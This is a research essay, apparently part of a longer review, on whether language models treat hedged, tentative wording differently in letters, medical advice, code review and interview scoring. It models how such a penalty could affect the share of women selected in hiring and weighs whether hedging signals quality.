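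The researchers also had GPT-4 compare direct and softer versions of job applications and resignation letters it had written, and say which writer seemed more competent. Of 105 pairs, it chose the direct version in 25 and the softer version in 11, and called 67 a tie. It also more often thought the direct writer was smarter, but the gap was smaller when it judged which writer seemed more senior or powerful. The direct versions may therefore have a slight advantage, though a human employer might not have noticed the differences GPT-4 did.

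Part of the measured difference may come from the model's opening remarks rather than the letters themselves. In one published example, the direct version tells the model to compose an email, and the reply begins with the subject line. The softer version begins "Let's compose an email together", and the reply opens by saying that the model would be happy to help. The researchers measured the whole reply, so a friendly introduction like this makes it more readable and less formal even if the email is just as good.

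Some rewrites also changed the request. One student had asked for help writing to a professor about a homework grade, but the rewrite asked for guidance on how to write the email, which invites advice instead of a draft. Three people compared 60 rewrites with the originals, and for 57 of them, at least two of the three judged that the rewrite asked for the same thing. But raters found the softer rewrites less realistic, giving them 3.35 out of 5 on average, against 4.33 for the direct ones and 4.37 for real prompts. One rewritten request for a visa letter asked whether the model could "possibly help us out", "if it's not too much trouble".

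The experiment can't isolate the effect of hedges because the softer register combined several features. Besides the four features they emphasise, the researchers told GPT-4 to use polite forms in the softer version, and numbers and words of quantity in the direct one. A request that gives numbers may well get a more precise reply, whether or not it contains "maybe".

The two registers also differ much more than women's and men's writing does. The softer email requests averaged 9.0 hedges and the direct ones 3.3, whereas women hedge only slightly more than men, if at all. If all the changes together move a letter by less than half a school year, the average difference between the letters women and men receive must be tiny. Someone of either sex who always writes in the softer register would see more of the effect.

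### Copying the user's style

Van Koevering and Field conclude that mirroring, in which a chatbot matches the user's tone, can't explain the results. They tested how well each property of a request predicted the same property of GPT-4's reply. The best predictor was the number of different words in a request for a job application, which accounted for 34% of the variation in that number in the replies. For measures of style, such as formality, the figure never exceeded about 8%. The two versions of a request differed by about 15 points in formality, but the replies differed by only two or three.

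This test is weaker than it looks, because mirroring could explain the entire difference between the two registers and still predict individual replies badly. Replies vary mostly because people ask for different things, and an email about a homework grade has little in common with one about a staff review. The difference between the two registers is only a small part of that variation.

The researchers also checked whether the hedges and other features that GPT-4 copied into its replies accounted for the differences in complexity. The copied features explained the differences only partly, and only for a few measures. This is better evidence that something else is happening, but that could still be a general shift towards a more casual style, unrelated to gender. The user gets the same letter whatever the cause, but the cause matters because Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may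 treat the softer register as a sign that the user is a woman, and then write in a stereotyped way.

### Names, probes and steering

The researchers compared wording with an explicit sign of gender by adding an instruction to each request to sign off with one of the most common men's or women's names in the 1990 US census. The gender of the name had no significant effect on any measure of the reply, while the register had effects similar to those in the main experiment. A test that only swapped names would therefore have missed the effect of register. But one name at the end of a prompt is a fairly weak cue, and a model could simply copy it into the letter.

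Van Koevering and Field then used probes to look inside the small Llama model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from these numbers. The probes identified the register of a request with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the sign-off name with 71.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Both probes were most accurate at the fifth of the model's 28 layers.

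Van Koevering and Field take this overlap as a hint that the model handles register and gender by a shared mechanism. But they also conclude that the two kinds of information are largely independent within that layer, which suggests otherwise. The 98.8% is also unsurprising, since the two registers use visibly different words. Tag questions, for example, were about forty times as common in the softer email requests. The probe shows that the model encodes how someone writes, but not that it infers the writer is a woman.

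In another test, called steering, the researchers calculated the average difference between the model's activations for the two registers and added it to the activations as the model wrote. A moderate push towards the softer register made the model hedge, with phrases like "I'm not sure". A push of the same size in the other direction produced formatting errors and stray place names instead of a more direct letter. Doubling the push in either direction produced strings of repeated words. The researchers conclude that the model's representation of register overlaps with information it needs to write coherently, so a developer couldn't simply subtract it. They tried only a few strengths on one small model, so a more precise method might work better.

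### Unsure patients

Researchers can compare a model's medical advice with a doctor's, whereas it is hard to say whether a slightly more formal email is a better one. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) used 61 questions from invented cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit. They had a Llama model rewrite each message in several ways, one of which made the patient sound unsure. "I've developed a rash on my arms and legs" became "I think I've developed a rash", with "perhaps", "maybe" and "I'm not sure" later in the message.

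Four models, including GPT-4, answered every version three times. The researchers recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage the problem at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test, referral or other medical resource. A model can also change its advice when it receives an identical message twice, so they subtracted the rate at which this happened. These are some of the remaining changes, in percentage points:

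| Rewrite | Any change in advice on managing at home | Change towards managing at home | Change away from seeing a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| Random typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 3.9 |

Hedging changed the advice on managing at home slightly more than typos did. It changed advice about clinicians by only 1.8 points and advice about tests and other resources by only 1.5. Typing in lower case reduced recommended care more than hedging did, and almost any change to a message could alter the models' advice, so patients who hedge do not seem to be at a special disadvantage in this experiment.

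Some of the changes were mistakes when judged against clinicians' answers. With hedged messages, models wrongly told patients to manage at home 2.3 percentage points more often, and wrongly failed to recommend a clinician 2.0 points more often. But Gourabathina and colleagues report that overall accuracy did not change, which implies that the rewrites also corrected some mistakes. They caution that they aimed to show that advice changes, and that nobody should expect it to change reliably in one direction.

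Across most of the rewrites, advice on whether to see a clinician changed more for female patients than for male patients, and more often towards less care. The same wording could therefore harm a woman more than a man, although this pattern spans many kinds of rewrite and is not specific to hedging.

### A comparison with physicians

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark from the next year, compared 7,356 annotations from ten physicians with the answers of five models. Physicians and models made the same three yes-or-no decisions about each patient. Three physicians read each version of a case, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. Their majority decision on the original version counted as the correct answer. The hedging was lighter this time, with no more than one or two hedges in a sentence.

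A hedge might change the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. In those cases, uncertain wording changed accuracy by the following percentage points:

| | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +1.5 | +1.0 | +2.8 |
| GPT-4o | −4.1 | −9.4 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B) | +4.3 | −21.8 | −22.8 |
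| MedGemma | −1.6 | +2.5 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −7.8 | −3.8 | −6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | −8.3 | −19.9 | −20.3 |

GPT-4o's accuracy on whether the patient should see a clinician fell from 96.0% to 86.6%, while the physicians' rose from 94.4% to 95.4%. MedGemma, a model designed for medicine, was much steadier but was among the least accurate models to begin with.

This comparison makes the physicians look better because it leaves out the cases in which their majority decision changed. For the decision about managing at home, that was 51 of 223 cases, or about 23%. Some of those changes probably reflect ordinary disagreement between doctors, since different people read the two versions. The results for all 165 Reddit cases don't have this exclusion. Averaged over the three decisions, the physicians' accuracy fell from 88.1% to 85.2% when the patient sounded unsure, while GPT-4o's fell more,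 from 89.9% to 81.6%.

The biggest drops in the table are not specific to hedging either. DeepSeek's accuracy on whether the patient should see a clinician fell by about 23 points when the researchers only swapped the patient's gender, and Qwen's fell by about 14. GPT-4o's fell by only 3, so tone seems to have mattered more for that model.

### Too much care or too little?

The 2025 study seems to suggest that patients who hedge get too little care. The 2026 benchmark found that models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and that the models' rate often rose further after a rewrite. Both findings can be true, because the first study counted changes and the second compared the final advice with what doctors thought necessary.

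Suppose 60 of 100 patients need to see a clinician, and a model sends 80. When the patients hedge, the model stops sending five of them but sends three others. By the first study's method, care has been reduced for 5% of patients, and the three added referrals don't count. By the second study's method, the model is still sending 78 patients when only 60 need to go.

There is evidence that the earlier models did recommend too much care to begin with. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) put yes-or-no questions to nearly the same four models and to 36 medical students. The students recommended managing at home roughly 37 percentage points more often than the models, which almost never recommended it and almost always recommended a test or referral. Medical students are less reliable judges than experienced doctors, and these students often disagreed with one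 another, but their inexperience alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The form of the question probably matters too. In the first study, the models wrote free-text replies, and another model classified them. A reply that suggests a home remedy and tells the patient to call the clinic if it fails could be classified as advice to manage at home, but the model that wrote it might answer "no" if asked directly whether the patient should manage at home. The two studies also tested different models and used different models to write the hedges.

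Hedging can also push advice in opposite directions for different patients. In one example from the 2026 benchmark, a patient with stomach pain had eaten something "somewhat spicy" and guessed "that's probably why". In the hedged version, the food was "possibly spicy" and "could be contributing". All five models then recommended a test or other resource that none had recommended before and that the physicians thought unnecessary. In another example, a cancer patient's "difficulty swallowing" became "some difficulty swallowing", and the patient asked whether it was "likely" a side effect instead of whether it was one. Four of the five models then stopped recommending a visit and a test, both of which the physicians thought the patient needed.

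These rewrites make the patient sound timid, but they also change the medical information. The first makes the patient sound less sure of their own explanation for the pain, which is a reason to look for another cause. The second makes the symptom sound milder. The physicians' decisions stayed the same, so the models still reacted too strongly, but a doctor could reasonably have taken these words into account.

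Companies have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, but newer models are not necessarily more consistent. In *StabilityBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in conversations with simulated users who differed in first language, education, insurance and whether they spoke assertively. The same model could answer a question correctly for one user and incorrectly for another. Speaking style was only one of the differences between users, so this is evidence of general instability, not of a penalty for hedging.

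### Help with programming

In the one study of real requests for code, hedging made no clear difference to the quality of the code. Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, collected programming conversations from 15 men and 13 women. The women used more hedging modal verbs, especially in the phrase "can you", which softens a request without expressing doubt about the problem.

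The researchers gave 34 of the requests to seven models and used software to check how complex the resulting code was and how easy it would be to maintain. They found no difference between women's and men's requests, or between direct requests ("do this") and indirect ones ("can you do this?"). With so few people and requests, they could have missed a small difference. In a separate experiment, 59 participants used a model of their choice to solve set tasks, and women's and men's code passed automatic tests at similar rates.

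Language models then reviewed the code and approved women's code more often than men's. The gap ranged from 2.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models to 16.4 for those run by the company Groq, and only Groq's was statistically significant (p = 0.04). One significant result among four comparisons is weak evidence of a preference for women. It also provides little evidence about hedging, because the reviewers judged the finished code and not the way someone had asked for it. When Janzen and colleagues varied the style of the prompts in a simulation, the style did affect the length of the code and how easy it was to maintain.

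## How large a gap between women and men can a hedging penalty produce?

A hedging penalty probably makes little difference to women's and men's average scores, but it can matter more when an employer takes only the highest scorers. Nobody seems to have counted real applicants' hedges, scored their answers and compared how many women and men get through, all in one study. Any figure for the gap therefore has to combine results from separate studies, and is an illustration rather than an estimate.

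A few studies come close to measuring this gap. *Invisible Filters* looked at hedging in interview transcripts, but compared Britain with India rather than women with men. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reported a field experiment on automated interviews and AI assessment, but focused on how employers interview people rather than how applicants speak. In another field experiment, Avery and co-authors found that an AI tool would have to be substantially biased against women to produce less gender diversity than hiring without AI. A tool could therefore penalise hedging and still leave women better off than they were under the human recruiters it replaced.

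### The average gap

Suppose 50% of women's answers contain hedges and 46% of men's do. The ratio between these figures is about the same as in Arnell's job interviews. Suppose also that each hedged answer loses 0.666 points on a five-point scale, the average penalty that Kharchenko and colleagues found in seven language models. The gap between the average woman and the average man is then:

(0.50 − 0.46) × 0.666 ≈ 0.027 points

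Even with the harshest model's 1.30-point penalty, the gap would be only 0.05 points, because men hedge almost as often as women. In this example, men give 46 of every 96 hedged answers. Anyone who hedges still loses two-thirds of a point for each hedged answer, which could easily keep them from getting the job.

Another method gives a similar figure. The published samples of hedged answers had about 60 hedges per thousand words. If the penalty grows in proportion to the number of hedges, each extra hedge per thousand words lowers the score by about 0.011 points, and the difference of 1.78 hedges per thousand words in Arnell's interviews would produce a gap of 0.02 points.

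### Taking only the highest scorers

Employers usually care about who clears a cut-off, and a small difference in averages can have a larger effect there. Suppose a candidate's score depends on two things, how free of hedges their speech is (*U*) and how skilled they are (*A*):

*S* = *wU* + √(1 − *w*²) × *A*

*U* and *A* are unrelated to each other, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 within each sex. Women and men are equally skilled. The weight *w* sets how much hedging matters, and the square root keeps the spread of the scores the same whatever the weight. At *w* = 1, the score measures only hedging. Hedging accounts for 25% of the variation in scores at *w* = 0.5 and 9% at *w* = 0.3.

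If women and men differ in hedging by *d* standard deviations, their average scores differ by *wd*. With equal numbers of women and men, the selection ratio, which is the share of women selected divided by the share of men, is:

[1 − Φ(*c* + *wd*/2)] / [1 − Φ(*c* − *wd*/2)]

Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value, and *c* is the cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If *d* is 0.23, the average difference in tentative language that Leaper and Robnett found, the weight is 0.5, and the employer selects the top 10%, then the cut-off is 1.284. A woman has to score 1.341 standard deviations above the average woman to be selected, which 9.0% of women do. A man has to score 1.226 above the average man, which 11.0% of men do. Women are therefore selected at 0.82 times the rate of men.

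| Weight on hedging | Half selected | Top 10% selected | Top 1% selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The ratio falls as selection gets stricter because a bell curve thins out faster further from its middle, so the same shift in scores removes a larger share of the people above the cutoff. The number of women who lose out also falls. With 1,000 women, 1,000 men and a weight of 0.5, women lose about 23 places when half of the people are selected, 10 when the top 10% are, and one or two when the top 1% are.

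The figures for the top 1% also depend heavily on the assumption that women's and men's scores have the same spread. Even with no hedging penalty and identical averages, the ratio for the top 1% would be 0.73 if women's scores varied 5% less than men's. If women's scores varied more, the extra spread could hide a real penalty.

### The four-fifths rule

The EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, uses a rough rule to judge gaps like these. Federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the rule, and National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026, but the four-fifths comparison is useful whatever the guidelines' legal force.

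Three of the nine cases in the table fall below 0.8: the top 10% and top 1% when only hedging counts, and the top 1% when hedging has a weight of 0.5. If *d* is 0.23, hedging alone cannot put an employer who selects half the applicants below 0.8 at any weight. An employer who selects the top 10% falls below 0.8 when the weight exceeds about 0.55, and one who selects the top 1% does so when it exceeds about 0.36.

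The line is not strict in either direction. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. A ratio also doesn't show how many people are affected. When the top 1% are selected on hedging alone, the ratio is a low 0.54, but the selection rates are only 0.7% and 1.3%.

### A smaller difference in hedging

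A *d* of 0.23 is probably too high for a job interview. It covers all tentative language, and many of the studies behind it observed undergraduates in laboratories. Leaper and Robnett's narrower averages give these ratios:

| Difference between women and men | Top 10%, weight 1 | Top 1%, weight 1 | Top 10%, weight 0.5 | Top 1%, weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (hedges only) | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
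| 0.10 (adults other than undergraduates) | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 0.09 (outside laboratories) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

With a weight of 0.5, none of these falls below four-fifths. The true difference could be even smaller, because the confidence interval for studies outside laboratories runs from −0.01 to 0.19.

The average gap of 0.027 points is another guide to what is realistic. If candidates' scores have a standard deviation of half a point, that gap is about 0.05 standard deviations, less than half the gap in the worked example. The selection ratio would be 0.91 for the top 10% and 0.87 for the top 1%. On this evidence, a hedging penalty is more likely to take a modest share of places from women than to push an employer below the four-fifths line.

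### Several rounds of screening

Small gaps can add up when candidates go through several rounds. Suppose an employer uses three rounds, each with a weight of 0.5 on hedging, *d* at 0.23 and a pass mark that half of all applicants would reach. The ratio in each round is 0.91, which is above four-fifths. If the rounds are independent, the three ratios multiply to about 0.76, which is below it.

Real rounds are unlikely to be independent, because someone who hedges in the first interview will probably hedge in the next. The first round removes many of the heaviest hedgers of both sexes, so later rounds have less hedging to penalise. If a candidate hedges equally in every round and only skill is tested afresh, the overall ratio is about 0.81. If every round reuses the same score and pass mark, the ratio stays at 0.91.

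Research on promotion gives similar reasons for caution. In a well-known simulation by Martell and colleagues, slight bias in performance ratings grew into a large shortage of women at the top of a company. Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024) replicated it in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* and found that the result required decades of typical promotion cycles, a constant gap in average ratings, and employees leaving at random at a low, steady rate. When they changed the assumptions, a difference in the spread of women's and men's ratings could often matter more than a difference in the averages.

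### One model, many employers

If many employers use the same model, a candidate who fails at one may fail at all of them. If ten employers each selected half their applicants, again with a weight of 0.5, and judged independently, about 0.15% of women and 0.06% of men would fail at all ten. If all ten used the same model, pass mark and recorded answers, the figures would be 52% and 48%. The ratio between women and men is smaller with a shared model, but far more people of both sexes are rejected by every employer.

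Real hiring data show a weaker version of this. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics. Its software scores applicants on how they play online games, so it can't penalise anyone's speech. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none, and of those who applied for ten, 4% were recommended for none. Both figures are higher than chance would predict.

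Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 big American companies. They found no excess of candidates who were turned down everywhere. This suggests that the shared vendor caused the excess in their own data, although the two datasets also cover different jobs and countries.

Most of the pymetrics employers had separate models, and the results varied enough between models for most people to be recommended by some of them. When Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52. But applicants who chose among the kinds of job they might realistically seek would need about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

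Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that a shared model need not leave more people out of work. The ten-employer example assumes a fixed pass mark, so employers who judge independently accept more people between them. If the number of jobs is fixed instead, the same number of candidates go without one whether or not employers share a model. The candidate the first employer ranks second may be the second employer's first choice, because the top candidate has already taken a job.

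Hedden and Raghavan are right about the total, but a shared model can still change which candidates go without a job. Whether it leaves people who hedge worse off depends on the alternative. All seven models that Kharchenko and colleagues tested gave hedged answers lower scores, so switching to a different model might not help a candidate much. Switching to human interviewers who vary in how much they mind hedging probably would help. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every decision comes from one algorithm.

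### Why an employer may miss the gap

An employer needs many applicants to detect a gap this small. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference in average scores at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 15.7/d² applicants in each group, where d is the difference measured in standard deviations. That is roughly 1,200 women and 1,200 men for the difference of 0.115 in the worked example, and more than 6,000 of each for a difference of 0.05.

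Looking only at who got through takes even more people, because it throws away most of the information in the scores. The usual test, which Bommasani and colleagues also used, compares the selection rates of the two groups, *s*₁ and *s*₂:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants and *p* is the overall selection rate. A *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant. An employer needs about 3,500 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between selection rates of 9.0% and 11.0%.

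Few vacancies attract that many. The average position in the pymetrics data had 2,404 applications, but gender was missing for 52% of applicants. A position of that size with the same mix as the whole dataset would have about 470 applicants known to be women and 680 known to be men. An employer would have roughly an even chance of detecting the gap in scores and a one in five chance of detecting the gap in selection.

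The four-fifths ratio is also unreliable when numbers are small. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for 20 places and the employer treats them identically. Women's selection rate will still fall below four-fifths of men's about 24% of the time by chance. With the hedging penalty from the worked example, the figure rises to about 40%, so one round of hiring isn't enough to tell whether an employer is biased. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the EEOC's guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere.

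Combining different jobs to get a larger sample can hide a gap, as it did when language models screened résumés for 98 occupations. Across all the pymetrics positions, the selection rate was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants after correction for the number of tests, and 17.6% did without the correction. These results concern race rather than sex.

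An advantage elsewhere in the process can also hide a hedging penalty. Under the guidelines, if the whole selection process for a job shows no adverse impact, federal agencies will not usually expect the employer to check each part of it. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment in which five leading language models favoured female candidates over equally qualified men. A model that did this and also marked down hedged language might select women and men at equal rates. If the employer then hid the applicants' names, women could lose the advantage but still face the penalty.

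## Can marking down hedges be justified as a measure of quality?

A penalty for hedging is fair to the extent that hedging shows how good an answer or a candidate is. In the formula for the score gap, *v* is the fair deduction for a hedge.

There is a reasonable case that *v* is above zero. A candidate who says a repair "will" work claims more than one who says it "might", so their answers differ. People often hedge because they don't know something, and employers want to find out who doesn't know. Sounding sure is also part of some jobs, such as selling or arguing in court. The evidence supports some of these points, but not a flat deduction for every hedge.

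### Do hedged and plain answers mean the same thing?

Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Hedging Make You a Better Communicator?* gives the example of a mechanic who tells a customer that a repair "might" work, and suggests that the customer would be less likely to agree to it. "Might" changes the claim, since "this will work" is false if the repair fails and "this might work" isn't. The customer's reluctance is a response to the worse odds the mechanic has given the repair, not prejudice against a way of speaking.

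This objection applies to some of the simulated interviews. In one pair published by Kharchenko and colleagues, the candidates are asked about their greatest strength as a software engineer. The plain candidate names problem-solving, but the hedged candidate calls it "one of my strengths", which doesn't quite answer the question. The plain candidate also claims to break problems into parts and "apply efficient algorithms", while the hedged candidate claims only to "enjoy" breaking down complex issues and finding solutions. A grader who doesn't mind "I think" could still prefer the plain answer because it describes what the candidate does rather than what they like. Part of the models' penalty may therefore be a fair response to weaker content.

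This explanation fits other experiments less well. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges to scientific papers and changed nothing else, all three models they tested gave the papers lower scores. In the EMBER benchmark, GPT-4o had a reference answer to compare with each response, but it still rejected more correct responses when they sounded unsure.

The objection is also stronger for approximators such as "mainly", which change the claim itself, than for shields such as "I think". In Arnell's job interviews, women's and men's hedging differed most in verbs like "think", where the objection is weakest.

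A bolder claim is better only if the speaker has good grounds for it. A candidate who promises that an untested repair will work hasn't shown more skill than one who says it might, and runs a bigger risk of being wrong.

### What hedges reveal about knowledge

The best evidence that hedges reveal ignorance comes from research on eyewitnesses. Psychologists can check a witness's statements against a film of the event, but an interviewer can rarely check a candidate's account of an old project.

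In *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2022) showed 56 people a film of a staged assault, then interviewed them immediately and again two weeks later. The witnesses rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. Of the 5,918 statements with a rating, 74% were correct. Each extra hedge, such as "I think" or "maybe", was associated with 29% lower odds that a statement was correct, even after the researchers accounted for long pauses, fillers and the witness's own confidence rating. The hedges therefore contained information about accuracy that the rating did not.

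The researchers describe a statement without hedges as 29% more likely to be correct than a statement with one, but 0.71 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If a statement without hedges is correct 74% of the time, a statement with one hedge is correct about 67% of the time. *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson, 2019), a smaller study with 22 witnesses, implies almost the same odds ratio, 0.70. Its review of earlier research describes the link between confidence and accuracy as consistently positive but imperfect.

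An evaluator who ignores every hedge therefore loses some information. However, these studies mostly compare statements by the same witness, so they show that a person's hedged statements are less reliable than their plain ones. An interviewer ranking candidates needs to know whether people who hedge more are less reliable than people who hedge less.

Suppose two witnesses each make 100 statements and get 80 right. The first hedges 10 statements and gets 5 of them right, while the second hedges 40 and gets 28 right. Both are less accurate when they hedge. The first is right on 50% of hedged statements and 83% of the rest, and the second on 70% and 87%. A deduction for every hedge would rank the second witness lower without justification, since the two are equally accurate overall.

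Wording is also a better guide to accuracy for some people than for others. Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and Dodson (2022), in *The language of accurate and inaccurate eyewitnesses*, used machine learning to analyse how witnesses described their confidence when identifying someone in a line-up. The wording helped to predict whether they were right, even when the researchers already had numerical ratings and response times, but it was more informative when the witness was good at recognising faces. If interviews are similar, wording is least informative about the weak candidates an employer most wants to identify.

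In the 2022 study, hesitations such as "uh" were slightly more common in correct statements than in incorrect ones. An interviewer who treats "um" and "I think" as parts of one nervous style is therefore combining hedging, a modest sign of error, with hesitation, which may not be a sign of error.

### Confidence without ability

People can hedge less without learning anything. The witnesses in the 2022 study hedged and paused less in the second interview, although the number of details they recalled hardly changed. The half who had written down their memories several times between the interviews became 6.5 percentage points more confident in their incorrect statements, while their confidence in the correct ones did not change significantly.

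Gustafsson and colleagues also describe an older experiment in which people saw possible answers to general knowledge questions before taking a test. They later gave those answers faster and more confidently, even when the answers were wrong. This happens because people can't directly inspect how reliable a memory is and judge it partly by how easily it comes to mind. A candidate who has rehearsed common interview questions may sound more confident for the same reason.

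Cameron Anderson, Sébastien Brion, Don Moore and Jessica Kennedy found in 2012 that highly confident people gained higher status in groups whether or not their ability justified their confidence. Others in those studies were unlikely to discover these people's actual ability. In *When overconfidence is revealed to others* (2013), Kennedy, Anderson and Moore tested what happens when others do find out. People whose overconfidence was revealed still had higher status.

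Neither paper was about hedging, and status in a group isn't the same as a mark in an interview. But an interviewer usually has less chance than a colleague to find out that someone's confidence is unjustified, so the same mistake seems at least as likely in an interview.

### Equal scores and unequal self-descriptions

Confidence can also differ between groups that perform equally well. In *The Gender Gap in Self-Promotion*, Exley and Kessler (2022) gave online workers a 20-question test on maths and science. In the main version, 302 people then described how well they had done, including by rating from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that they had "performed well on the test". They knew that an employer might use one of their answers, and nothing else about them, to decide whether to hire them and how much to pay.

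Women rated their performance 12.68 points lower than men with the same test score, a large gap given that the average rating was 53. The researchers then told everyone exactly how many questions they had answered correctly and how they compared with 100 other people. When the participants rated themselves again, the gap was 7.01 points.

Women's and men's mistaken beliefs about their own scores probably explain some of the first gap. Across all the versions that used this test, women answered an average of 9.94 questions correctly and men 9.34, but women guessed they had answered 8.77 correctly and men guessed 11.05. An employer who hired people based on these guesses would have favoured men, who scored slightly lower.

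The remaining 7 points can't come from mistaken beliefs, because by then everyone knew their score. Women and men with the same score still described it differently. The men were not simply boasting to get hired, because the gap was just as large when no employer would see the ratings (13.46 points before people learned their scores and 8.01 afterwards). Telling people how others with the same score had rated themselves didn't close the gap.

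The gap did not always appear. On a test of verbal skills, women and men rated themselves about equally. They also gave similar ratings to other people's performance on the maths and science test, so women don't seem to have a stricter idea of what "performed well" means. Exley and Kessler found no gender difference in how much money people with equal scores said they deserved for their performance, perhaps because an amount of money is less open to interpretation than "well".

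Each extra point on the self-rating made an employer about one percentage point more willing to hire someone, and women were 9 to 12 percentage points less likely to be hired than men with the same test score. The employers saw only the self-rating, so this is the same mechanism as *d* × *p*, with self-ratings in place of hedges. Other participants didn't correct for the difference even when the researchers showed them the average self-ratings of women and men. They wrongly predicted that the men had done better on the test.

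A real interviewer learns much more than one number, so the effect on hiring would probably be smaller in practice. A low self-rating is also not the same as "I think" in the middle of a technical answer. But the study is good evidence that how confidently people describe their work can be a misleading guide to how well they did it, especially when people associate the work with men.

### Calibration

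A speaker is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose two candidates each identify the cause of a fault correctly 70% of the time. One says "probably", meaning 70%, and the other says "certainly", meaning 100%. They are equally good at diagnosis, but only the first gives an accurate idea of how often to expect a mistake. A rubric that rewards certainty gives the second candidate a higher mark for a less accurate report.

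The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, puts a number on the difference. It takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is right, 0 if it is wrong), squares it, and averages the result over many claims. Lower scores are better:

"Probably": 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

"Certainly": 0.7 × (1 − 1)² + 0.3 × (1 − 0)² = 0.30

Even a candidate who says "maybe", meaning 50%, would get 0.25 and beat the one who is always certain.

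But hedging too much also makes a report less accurate. If both candidates were right 95% of the time, "probably" would score 0.11 and "certainly" 0.05. With these two meanings, "certainly" is the better word for anyone who is right more than 85% of the time. Penalizing needless hedging can therefore be fair, but only if the evaluator knows how often the candidate is right, and a short interview seldom provides enough answers to judge that.

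Hedges are most useful when a speaker uses them selectively. Imagine an engineer who makes ten plain claims that are each 95% likely to be right and ten hedged claims that are each 70% likely to be right. On average, 3.5 of the twenty will be wrong, and three of those mistakes will be among the hedged claims. A colleague with time to check ten claims can check the hedged ones and expect to find three mistakes. If the engineer had stated everything with the same confidence, the colleague would have to choose at random and would expect to find only 1.75.

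Scientists hedge to show which of their claims need more evidence, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change goes further by defining "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. A doctor who calls a lump "probably" harmless before the biopsy gives the patient better information than one who promises that it is harmless, and also gives the patient a reason to come back for the result. In court, Gustafsson and colleagues note, confident but mistaken witnesses have contributed to many wrongful convictions.

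### Jobs that require assurance

In other work, hedging can be a fault. A flight attendant evacuating a burning plane should give instructions without hedging. Salespeople and trial lawyers need to persuade, and listeners in the courtroom experiments found witnesses who spoke plainly more convincing. An employer can reasonably test for assurance in such jobs, and discrimination law has a defence for job-related criteria.

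The test should resemble the work, though. An employer who wants to know whether applicants can give clear orders should ask them to do so, because someone who says "I think" when discussing their career may still be clear in an emergency. In Palomares's experiment, how tentatively people wrote depended on the topic and the reader, so a conversation about past projects is a poor guide to how someone will address passengers or a jury.

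The argument also applies to fewer jobs than an employer might think. Kharchenko and colleagues simulated interviews for software engineers, who mostly need to be right about code and to warn colleagues when they are unsure. In Fragale's experiment, people preferred the colleague with the less powerful style for work that depends on close cooperation.

### Does hedging in an interview predict job performance?

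There seems to be no study of whether candidates who hedge more in interviews go on to do their jobs worse. Without one, nobody can say what *v* is for a job interview. An employer who claims that its penalty measures quality and a critic who claims that hedging is unrelated to quality are therefore both guessing.

Research on self-presentation more broadly suggests that a deduction for hedging could easily be too large. A meta-analysis by Murray Barrick and colleagues found that impression management, meaning what candidates do to make themselves look good, had a correlation of 0.47 with interview ratings but only 0.15 with ratings of job performance. Squaring these figures shows that impression management is associated with about 22% of the variation in interview ratings and 2% of the variation in job performance ratings. How candidates present themselves may therefore be slight evidence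 of how they will work, but interviewers seem to respond to it far more strongly than that justifies.

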